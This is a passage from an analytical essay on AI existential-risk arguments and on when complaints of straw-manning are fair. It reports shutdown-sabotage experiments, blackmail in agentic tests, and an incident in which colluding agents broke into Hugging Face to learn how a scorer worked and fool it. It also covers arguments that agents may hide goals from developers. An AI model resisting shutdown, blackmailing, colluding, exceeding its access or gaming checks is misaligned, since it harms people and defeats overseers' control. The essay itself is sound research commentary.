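Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a much less dramatic test. Partway through a series of maths problems, a model is told that requesting the next one will shut down its computer. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that several models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown.

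The results depend heavily on wording. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply. This test is stricter than Palisade's, since a model that only tried to save its answers first would fail.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
| --- | --- |
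| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Palisade's own version of the priority rule lowered resistance in most models but didn't remove it, and Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. In a small replication published by BlueDot Impact, which used a politer instruction to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs.

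A survival instinct would not explain these results well. Threatening to wipe Gemini made no difference once it was told which instruction took priority, and it never resisted after it had submitted its answers. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that training led some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions.

Role-playing science fiction doesn't explain the results well either. Telling a model that its makers are about to wipe it and install its successor makes the test more like a film plot, so we might expect more resistance if the model were role-playing, but resistance didn't increase. Gemini did, however, often raise the possibility that it was in a test. In 33% of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

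The model behaved most like Russell's coffee robot, which has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one reader argued that instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour. On this view, a clear instruction stops it because current models prioritise obeying over finishing the task, and developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A member of the team answered that the results show only "narrow" convergence, in which a model protects its current task, and don't show that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself.

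I think both are right.

Narrow convergence refutes the claim that only an evolved creature would resist being switched off. But an incentive that one sentence in the prompt can override is much weaker than one that would lead a system to disempower humanity, and the test doesn't show whether the incentive gets stronger as systems take on longer tasks.

### Changing what the model reads

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. If the role-play explanation is right, changing the text about AI in the early stages of training should change how the assistant behaves.

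Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had resorted to blackmail mainly because nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations, so when it had to act through tools such as email, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave. They think it probably learned this from science fiction. They also considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but decided this was not the main cause. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

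There is some good evidence for this objection. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were no longer playing the character its safety training had given it. Researchers also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

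But a successful remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem. The most efficient remedy in the study was a small set of conversations, unrelated to fictional AIs, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This training reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three tests. Thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in scenarios like the tests reduced it only to 15%. So stories about well-behaved AIs may help because they teach ethical reasoning, whether or not stories about misbehaving AIs caused the problem.

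To test the cause directly, researchers have to control what a model reads from the start of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most text about AI filtered out, including stories about characters like HAL 9000. The other two got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. In one model's documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. These scenarios came in two sets, and the artificial documents covered situations like those in only one set.

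| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

So what a model reads about AI does affect its choices. Tice and colleagues call the harmful version "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they take from Alexander Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorem paper. But the extra bad examples had a small effect, and only on the situations they covered, while good examples had a much larger effect that carried over to the other questions.

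The effect of the good examples also lasted after all four models went through the same training as assistants. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Bad examples added only near the end of pretraining could do more lasting damage.

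A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect confusion, and the differences between models are more informative than the levels. These models are also far smaller than the ones people use, and picking one of two answers is very different from sending a threatening email. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of science fiction either, because the filter also removed research and journalism about AI, and the artificial documents included academic papers and news articles as well as stories. If text about misaligned AI does make models worse, the people who write warnings about it may be partly to blame.

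### What follows if the stories are to blame

If stories caused the blackmail, the experiment would be much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. Say, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.9 probability of resorting to blackmail if it reasons its way to self-protection and a 0.1 probability if it doesn't. Seeing blackmail would then multiply the odds that it reasons this way by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If stories raise the second probability to 0.8, the odds go up by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

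The role-play explanation is therefore a real objection to citing the blackmail as proof of Power-Seeking. But it only returns the probability of Power-Seeking to about what it was before the experiment. Carlsmith made his argument four years before the experiment, so a critic who wants to show that Power-Seeking is unlikely needs another reason.

Role-play is another way for AI to cause harm. Kyle Johnson would receive the same email whether Claude had reasoned its way to blackmail or copied it from a thriller. Boudry and Mitchell both accept this, and both warn against giving today's systems free access to people's bank accounts. Role-play also gives some support to Alignment Difficulty. As with emergent misalignment, Claude picked up behaviour its developers hadn't intended, in this case from fictional villains, and Anthropic's safety training at first failed to prevent it.

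A model acting out science fiction seems less likely to lead to Disempowerment. Taking control from humanity would presumably require a long effort against human resistance, and a model that is only following a plot may change course when the plot changes. The risk is harder to dismiss for a long-running agent, because it keeps reading what it has already written. If it has spent a day acting like a villain, its own notes may prompt it to continue.

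The explanation also gives some reason for optimism. If bad examples cause the behaviour, developers can add good ones, and the results from both studies suggest that this takes few resources and works fairly well. That would make Alignment Difficulty less likely. But it is hard to know whether the improvement extends beyond the tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but that models from several companies misbehaved in new simulations, for example by secretly altering research they objected to. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The paper also mentions a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a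 software project.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to attribute to a staged story. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. For METR's account of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read messages and reasoning from the agents.

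About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that some agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain credentials and shared computing infrastructure.

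This looks like the pursuit of instrumental goals. Credentials, computers and information about the scorer were useful for getting a passing score, and the agents went after them without a prompt about an affair or a threatened wipe. LeCun said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked, but METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A defender of the role-play explanation could reply that the test had cast the agents as hackers, and that some of their messages do read like fiction. One agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!" But the test scenario did not include a message board or an attack on Hugging Face.

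The agents showed little sign of an instinct to survive. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that cared above all about staying in operation wouldn't do this, but some of the agents that took risks for the group believed they had already been disqualified and so had little to lose. Greenblatt also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their deception was aimed at the scorer.

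The incident is weaker evidence for convergence, which is a claim about many different final goals. These agents had nearly the same goal, a passing score on one test, and most of the activity came from one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. To support the broader thesis, researchers would need to see agents with quite different tasks seeking the same kinds of access and resources. The agents' aims also fell far short of what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking control over humanity. The evidence is also limited because the investigators covered mainly one week of activity and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

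## When is the complaint of a straw man fair?

Proponents of AI risk arguments often accuse critics of attacking a straw man. A trope objection misses the argument under discussion, but a straw man also misleads an audience about what the other side thinks. Someone who tells film fans that computers can't hate them doesn't mislead them if they were worried about hatred.

### Distorting, selecting and inventing

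Textbooks usually describe a straw man as misstating a position and then refuting the misstatement. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added a form that requires no misstatement. A critic can report an argument exactly as its author meant it and still mislead by choosing a weak one, as Skeptic Ink's *The Use and Misuse of Straw Men in Argumentation* (2014) explains. This is unfair to the opposition as a whole more than to any single opponent.

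Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguished three forms in 2011 and describe them again in *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014). The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | What the critic does | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straw man in the textbook sense | Distorts a position | A proponent writes that a system may resist shutdown so that it can finish its task. The critic replies, "She thinks computers are afraid to die, and computers aren't afraid of anything." |
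| Weak man | Refutes a poor argument that someone really holds, as if it stood for the rest | The critic refutes a video blogger who says his chatbot has woken up and wants revenge, and concludes that AI is no threat. |
| Hollow man | Invents a silly position and gives it to a vague group | "Some people in Silicon Valley think their toaster is plotting against them." |

*The weak man*, a post on the blog The Non Sequitur, notes that the weak man ends the same way as the textbook straw man. The critic defeats a weak argument and claims to have defeated the strong one.

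Proponents of AI risk arguments can also straw-man each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues for AI risk on evolutionary grounds. In an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), he contrasts his argument with a rival view on which "any amount of misalignment results in doom" and the only AI that matters is in the top lab's server room. He names nobody who believes either claim, so a reader can't tell whether he is describing leading researchers, a fringe or nobody. Carlsmith certainly doesn't believe that any misalignment results in doom, since he describes misaligned systems that their operators can fix.

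Aikin and Casey don't think that distorting, selecting or inventing opposing arguments is always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help her improve. These moves become fallacious when someone uses them to end the discussion too early or to suggest that the other side isn't worth listening to.

### What a fair complaint needs

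Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, say that a straw man needs two things: a misrepresentation, and the function of refuting the opponent's position. If we add a requirement that guards against vague accusations, a fair complaint has to meet three conditions:

1. Named target: the person complaining says which critic misstated which argument.
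2. Real difference: the objection fails, or becomes much weaker, once we correct the misstatement.
3. Conclusion about the real position: the critic claims to have refuted what the proponent actually thinks, and not just the bad version.

Complaints often fail the first condition. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, which skluug quotes, the writer Sam Harris complained of a "straw-man counterargument" that everything they were saying was some version of a Hollywood scenario. He didn't name a critic who had made it, so his complaint could itself be a hollow man. Yudkowsky was a little more specific and blamed journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, but using that picture isn't the same as making the argument.

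Whether the complaint is fair also depends on which argument the critic was answering. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one in which AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. A critic who answers that argument hasn't distorted Carlsmith's.

We can test whether a critic's wording makes a real difference by correcting it and checking whether the objection is still as strong. Pinker wrote of a "Doomsday Computer" that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and advised people not to build one. His advice is just as good or bad without "malevolent", so a proponent who complains about that word has found no real difference. But if we replace "afraid to die" in the table with "unable to finish its task once it is off", the critic's observation that computers aren't afraid of anything no longer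 applies.

An example from skluug's post meets the first two conditions but not the third. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people to do things. Christiano replied that he meant influence over resources in general, and that controlling the military was a central example. The difference is large, but Matthews's mistake wasn't a straw man, because he was explaining the scenario, not trying to refute it.

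Searle's review is a harder case. Searle doesn't mention that Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A critic may argue that a position depends on something its author disclaims, because that is a disagreement about what the argument requires. But the critic should tell readers about the disclaimer, and Bostrom's defenders can fairly complain that Searle didn't.

Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for replacing a weak argument with a better one, and they warn that this can make earlier critics look as though they had attacked a straw man. In their example, the politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and his interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly disputed this. A blogger then defended Cantor with the much better claim that taxes fell overall under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty.

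Suppose a proponent of AI risk arguments says on television that an AI will want to live, as every animal does. A biologist answers that animals want to live because of natural selection. A defender then cites Carlsmith's six premises and accuses the biologist of attacking a straw man. The accusation is unfair, because she answered what the proponent said. But if she goes on to dismiss AI risk in general, she may still need to answer Carlsmith's argument.

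### Hendrycks and the selfish machine

Some proponents do rely on the feature that critics attack. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a conversation recorded between 2016 and 2019 that if people program advanced AI badly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) opens with this remark. The paper is a reply to Hendrycks, who developed the idea into a full argument. It runs roughly like this:

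1. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions, and they don't mention genes or living things.
2. AI development meets all three. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Animals and people help each other under special conditions, for example when they are relatives or can return favours, but these conditions are unlikely to make advanced AI help people.
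4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrates this with two companies, one that tells its AI agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't, so it tends to win, and other companies copy it.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions that kill another male's cubs leave more offspring, for example, but they aren't wicked. So "software has no ego" is a trope objection even when it is aimed at Hendrycks. "Nothing will select for selfish software" is a premise objection to his argument. LeCun and Zador's remark that AI did not go through natural selection is also a premise objection,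 at least if it applies to future systems too.

This argument differs from instrumental convergence. Hendrycks prefers the term "fitness convergence" and points out that hoarding power can make an agent less likely to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats the argument.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where one can attack it. Suppose 1% of AI agents bend the rules, and each generation they leave 10% more copies than the others. After n generations, the ratio of rule-benders to the rest is

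(1/99) × 1.1^n.

Rule-benders make up 54% of all agents after 50 generations and 99% after 100. AI generations could be very short, so this might not take long. Now suppose people inspect every generation and remove a share d of the rule-benders. The growth factor drops from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − d). If d is more than about 9%, the factor is less than 1 and the rule-benders die out.

Boudry and Friederich think that people are doing this kind of weeding and will probably continue. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild. But the kind that tends to produce selfish creatures is blind selection, where nobody chooses. Breeders have mostly selected dogs for being friendly and obedient, and they rarely breed dogs that attack people.

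Boudry and Friederich argue that whether AI is domesticated depends on who controls its reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild, so they consider AI domesticated. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could build AI systems that are very good at killing its enemies.

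Some worry that competition will push companies into accidentally breeding selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light helped bankrupt the airline. They admit that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor and that engineers understand its inner workings less well.

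Hendrycks anticipated part of this. He argues that breeding out selfishness may make an agent less competitive, so somebody else will build the selfish version. People may also notice the problem only once they depend on the agents, and an agent that understands how people are selecting it may hide the traits they want to remove. In the model, each of these lowers d, the share of rule-benders that inspectors catch. If they catch only 5%, the growth factor is 1.045 and the rule-benders spread again.

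Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that schemes to survive selection must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. This reply doesn't quite work, because an agent with any goal that its developers would remove has a reason to hide that goal, even if it doesn't care about its own survival. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which Boudry and Friederich set aside at the start as outside their paper's scope. Their reply is therefore a good answer to Hendrycks's argument alone, but a weaker one when that argument is combined with instrumental convergence.

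It would be unfair, though, to accuse Boudry and Friederich of attacking a straw man, because they name Hendrycks, set out his conditions and quote him at length. They also accept that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular account of the paper, Boudry says that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich, who worries more about AI in general, has become less worried about these scenarios.

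*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), also by Boudry, describes a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AI reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think AI that can evolve might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks we are further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

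### Gorillas and other animals

Proponents also compare AI with animals when their argument isn't about evolution. Russell's "gorilla problem" is that gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends on us because we are more intelligent. Boudry's popular account cites a writer who imagines a superintelligent predator species that would trample us like bugs.

Boudry replies that people and gorillas are both products of natural selection, and asks why an AI that isn't should want to dominate anyone. Whether this reply addresses the argument depends on what the proponent uses the animals to show. If they are supposed to show that a more intelligent species will want to rule, the reply challenges the central claim. But Russell asks whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Used in this way, the gorillas support Disempowerment,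 and a critic could accept the comparison while denying that AI will seek power at all. Still, a proponent who chooses an animal with such a well-known evolutionary history should expect critics to mention evolution.

### "This is not *Terminator*"

Many proponents try to prevent misunderstandings by saying that their concern is nothing like *The Terminator*. skluug argues that this disclaimer is misleading, since Skynet acts to preserve itself, not out of hatred. A proponent who says that the film is about hateful robots, and that real AI risk is about machines protecting their goals, distorts the film.

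skluug accepts several other objections to the comparison. A cyborg won't travel through time to kill anyone's mother. The film hardly shows superintelligence, since the humans get a roughly fair fight, so the real danger might be worse. And some researchers expect a different kind of catastrophe from the one in which a single system quickly becomes powerful.

skluug suspects that proponents use the disclaimer mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. The post calls this dishonest, and also bad tactics, because a listener who hears "it's not like *Terminator*" and then a description that sounds exactly like *Terminator* will wonder what the speaker is hiding.

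If skluug is right about the plot, "that's just Skynet" may be a fairly accurate summary of the argument. A proponent can't reply "straw man" merely because the critic mentioned a film. The proponent has to identify which part of the film the critic relies on. For example, a critic might say that no sensible government would connect one AI to all its weapons and leave it in charge. That objection is about Skynet, but it bears on Disempowerment.

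Critics may also answer the version of an argument that the public hears. Aikin and Casey allow this when a bad argument has many supporters and takes up much of the debate. In their example, a blogger claims that if gay people can marry, nothing will stop him from marrying his box turtle. Critics can fairly rebut this argument first, as long as they don't present it as the best the other side can offer. Likewise, a science columnist whose readers keep asking whether robots will wake up and hate them can explain why they shouldn't expect this. But if the headline is "Why AI will never destroy us", the column becomes a weak man, because it implies that the readers' fear is the best argument for AI risk.

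### Have the dismissers met the argument?

A complaint of a straw man often implies bad faith, but people also misstate arguments they have never properly encountered. The best evidence on how common this might be among AI experts comes from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% (111 people) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

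Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
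| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The middle column is 100% minus Field's two published figures. It shows that the paper's abstract is wrong to say that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, plus an unknown share of the remaining 63%. The correct figures still support Field's main point that most of these experts knew little or nothing about a thesis on which the best-known AI risk arguments rely.

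Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. Other answers showed a similar pattern. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

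Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. The correlation can't show this, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and they are the people most likely to be both worried and well read.

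A rough calculation shows how much difference such a small group can make. On the five-point question about whether the risk is overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.29, a gap of 1.72. Field gives the standard deviation of the answers as 1.19. Suppose that the safety researchers also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. Both of these numbers are guesses. If there were no relation at all within either group, the correlation in the whole sample would still be

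−(0.093 × 0.907 × 1.72 × 2.5) / (1.19 × 1.3) ≈ −0.23.

So the result could come entirely from the 9% who work on safety, in which case it would be no evidence of why an ordinary machine-learning researcher is skeptical.

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages: Russell on the fear of misaligned AI, Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the passages had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the argument. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of the idea.

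Although only 37% of respondents knew even a little about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", so at least some must have accepted something like the conclusion without knowing the term. But Field's wording, with "drives" that "spontaneously emerge", sounds more like the trope than like Bostrom's thesis, so we can't tell which of them a respondent who disagreed was rejecting.

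The written answers are just as mixed. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one expert mentioned the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Others said current methods won't lead to general AI, which is an objection to Possibility, or that the real danger is corporations using AI unethically.

There are possible explanations besides ignorance and distortion. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an EA Forum post by a proponent, suggests that many machine-learning researchers have no firm belief that AI will go well, only a vague sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming. Someone with this attitude could know the argument about instrumental convergence well and still not be moved by it. Some prominent skeptics have clearly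 heard the argument, since Russell explained it to LeCun in 2019.

### Popular objections without a trope

Many objections that reach newspapers don't mention evil or conscious machines. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three that they consider especially popular. Proponents who answer any of these by explaining that AI needn't be malicious miss the critic's point.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Such talk supposedly does this by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and focusing companies and politicians on the future. None of this makes any of Carlsmith's six premises less likely to be true. A person could accept all six and still think such talk does more harm than good.

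Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. These few examples can't rule out some distraction, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs.

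In the Argument from Human Frailty, the critic says that AI becomes dangerous only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice. Since we already have good reasons to reduce these, the critic concludes that we needn't spend much on studying AI takeover. This argument too is mainly about priorities. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If the critic counts this as human frailty too, then every technological disaster counts, and the argument no longer helps us decide what to do. We might have to study takeover scenarios just to find out which frailties matter.

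Supporters of the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument do deny a premise. They think that people will have several chances to prevent Disempowerment, for example by choosing not to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy, or give AI control of weapons. Blake Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would need us, much as we need plants for oxygen.

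Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past any checkpoint that came after its creation. They think stopping before one is built is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined it. That is a fair reason to doubt that companies will stop voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence of what governments might do after a serious accident.

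The paper should meet the same standard as the critics it discusses. One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, and all of them say that they care less about matching any individual's exact views than about assessing the reasoning. They don't invent an opponent, since they present the arguments as reconstructions and invite others to improve them. But they leave out one of Melanie Mitchell's objections. They quote her as a critic who thinks that existential risk takes the focus away from more important problems. In the same quotation, she says she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. That is a premise objection to Alignment Difficulty, and none of the three reconstructed arguments includes it. A proponent who cited the paper as a refutation of Mitchell would therefore be making a weak man of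 her.

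## How can a reviewer check whether a criticism engages a premise?

A reviewer can go through a criticism one claim at a time and ask how each claim would affect the argument if it were true. The order of the steps matters because each step relies on the earlier ones.

1. Find the target the critic names. A claim that misses one argument for AI risk may be a good objection to another. If the critic names no target, the reviewer should say so and choose the version that best fits the critic's wording.
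2. Write out the target's premises in its author's words. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, points out that nothing in a straw man need look wrong by itself. The fault shows only when we compare it with a more accurate account of the position, and a paraphrase from memory may already contain the distortion.
3. Strike every trope from the criticism and see what claim remains. The reviewer needs the premises first, because they determine what counts as a trope. Selfishness plays no part in Carlsmith's argument, for example, but Hendrycks's depends on it.
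4. Suppose the remaining claim is true, and ask which premise becomes less likely. This stops reviewers from dismissing an objection as irrelevant when they merely disagree with it.
5. If no premise becomes less likely, look for the nearest premise objection and mark it as the reviewer's own. The critic may have worded a good point badly, but readers need to know who made the point.
6. Ask whether a holder of each view would accept the summary. By now the reviewer has reworded both sides and may have distorted either.

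The last step resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that critics should restate a position so fairly that its holder would find no fault with the restatement. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, notes that people sometimes confuse this with improving the opponent's argument. Dennett's rule requires only a fair and clear restatement.

A criticism can engage a premise and still be wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 951 critiques of arguments on topics including AI safety, with separate scores for how central the critique's target is to the argument and how successfully the critique attacks it. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true,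 so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection the top score of 1 for centrality but 0.1 or less for strength, presumably because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes.

### The five results

Each claim in a criticism gets one of five results, so a single article may earn several. The examples are invented replies to Carlsmith.

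| Result | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent feature only | The claim denies a feature the argument doesn't use, and the critic's reasons don't support any nearby premise objection | "Silicon can't feel rage." |
| Repairable | The claim leaves every premise as likely as before, but the critic's own reasons support a premise objection close to it | "My calculator has never resisted being switched off, because it has nothing left to do after the sum." |
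| Premise engaged | The claim, if true, makes at least one premise less likely | "Companies will find bad goals in testing, since customers will sue them otherwise." |
| Different argument engaged | The claim bears on a premise of some other argument for AI risk | "Terrorists couldn't buy the ingredients, whatever a chatbot told them." |
| Another target | The claim is about something else, such as the proponents' motives or society's priorities | "Politicians should deal with biased hiring software first." |

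A straw man argument misrepresents a position in order to refute it. A critic whose claim has another target isn't doing that. For example, someone who wants politicians to deal with hiring software first has neither misrepresented an AI risk argument nor tried to refute it.

A critic who concludes that AI is safe because the people who warn about it are selling it makes a different mistake. This is an *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the person who makes a statement instead of the statement. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes casting suspicion on people's motives as one variant of it. But motives do matter when a reader relies on a proponent's judgement. If Carlsmith had a reason to exaggerate, readers should give less weight to his probabilities.

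### One passage, step by step

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes, "In his report, Joe Carlsmith asks us to fear machines that crave power. My satnav has never craved anything. It plans a route and stops when I get home. The people spreading this story have AI to sell."

The columnist names Carlsmith's report, so the reviewer copies out its six premises. The relevant premise, Power-Seeking, doesn't mention craving. Thorstad's nearly verbatim version is "Some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways".

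When the reviewer removes the part about craving, two claims remain. The first is that a satnav stops when it has finished its task, and the second is that the people who warn about AI are selling AI.

The reviewer now supposes that both claims are true. Satnavs do stop, but Carlsmith's premises are about far more capable systems, so no premise becomes less likely. The claim about selling AI doesn't affect any premise either, and its result is "another target".

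The closest objection to a premise is that powerful AI systems, like the satnav, will care only about their current task and so have little use for power. That would make Power-Seeking less likely. The columnist observes that the satnav stops, which gives this objection a little support, so the result is "repairable". The reviewer should write something like "The column doesn't argue this, but a stronger version would say that advanced systems will also stop when they finish."

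Finally, the reviewer considers whether each side would accept the summary. The columnist probably would, as long as the review doesn't credit them with a theory of advanced AI that they never stated. Carlsmith would accept the wording of Power-Seeking but not the columnist's "crave". It would be fair to call this a straw man, because the columnist names Carlsmith, makes a point about craving that fails once we correct the word, and treats his real position as refuted.

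### What each result does to the probability

Carlsmith's 2021 estimates show how much the result matters. In the order of the premises, they multiply to

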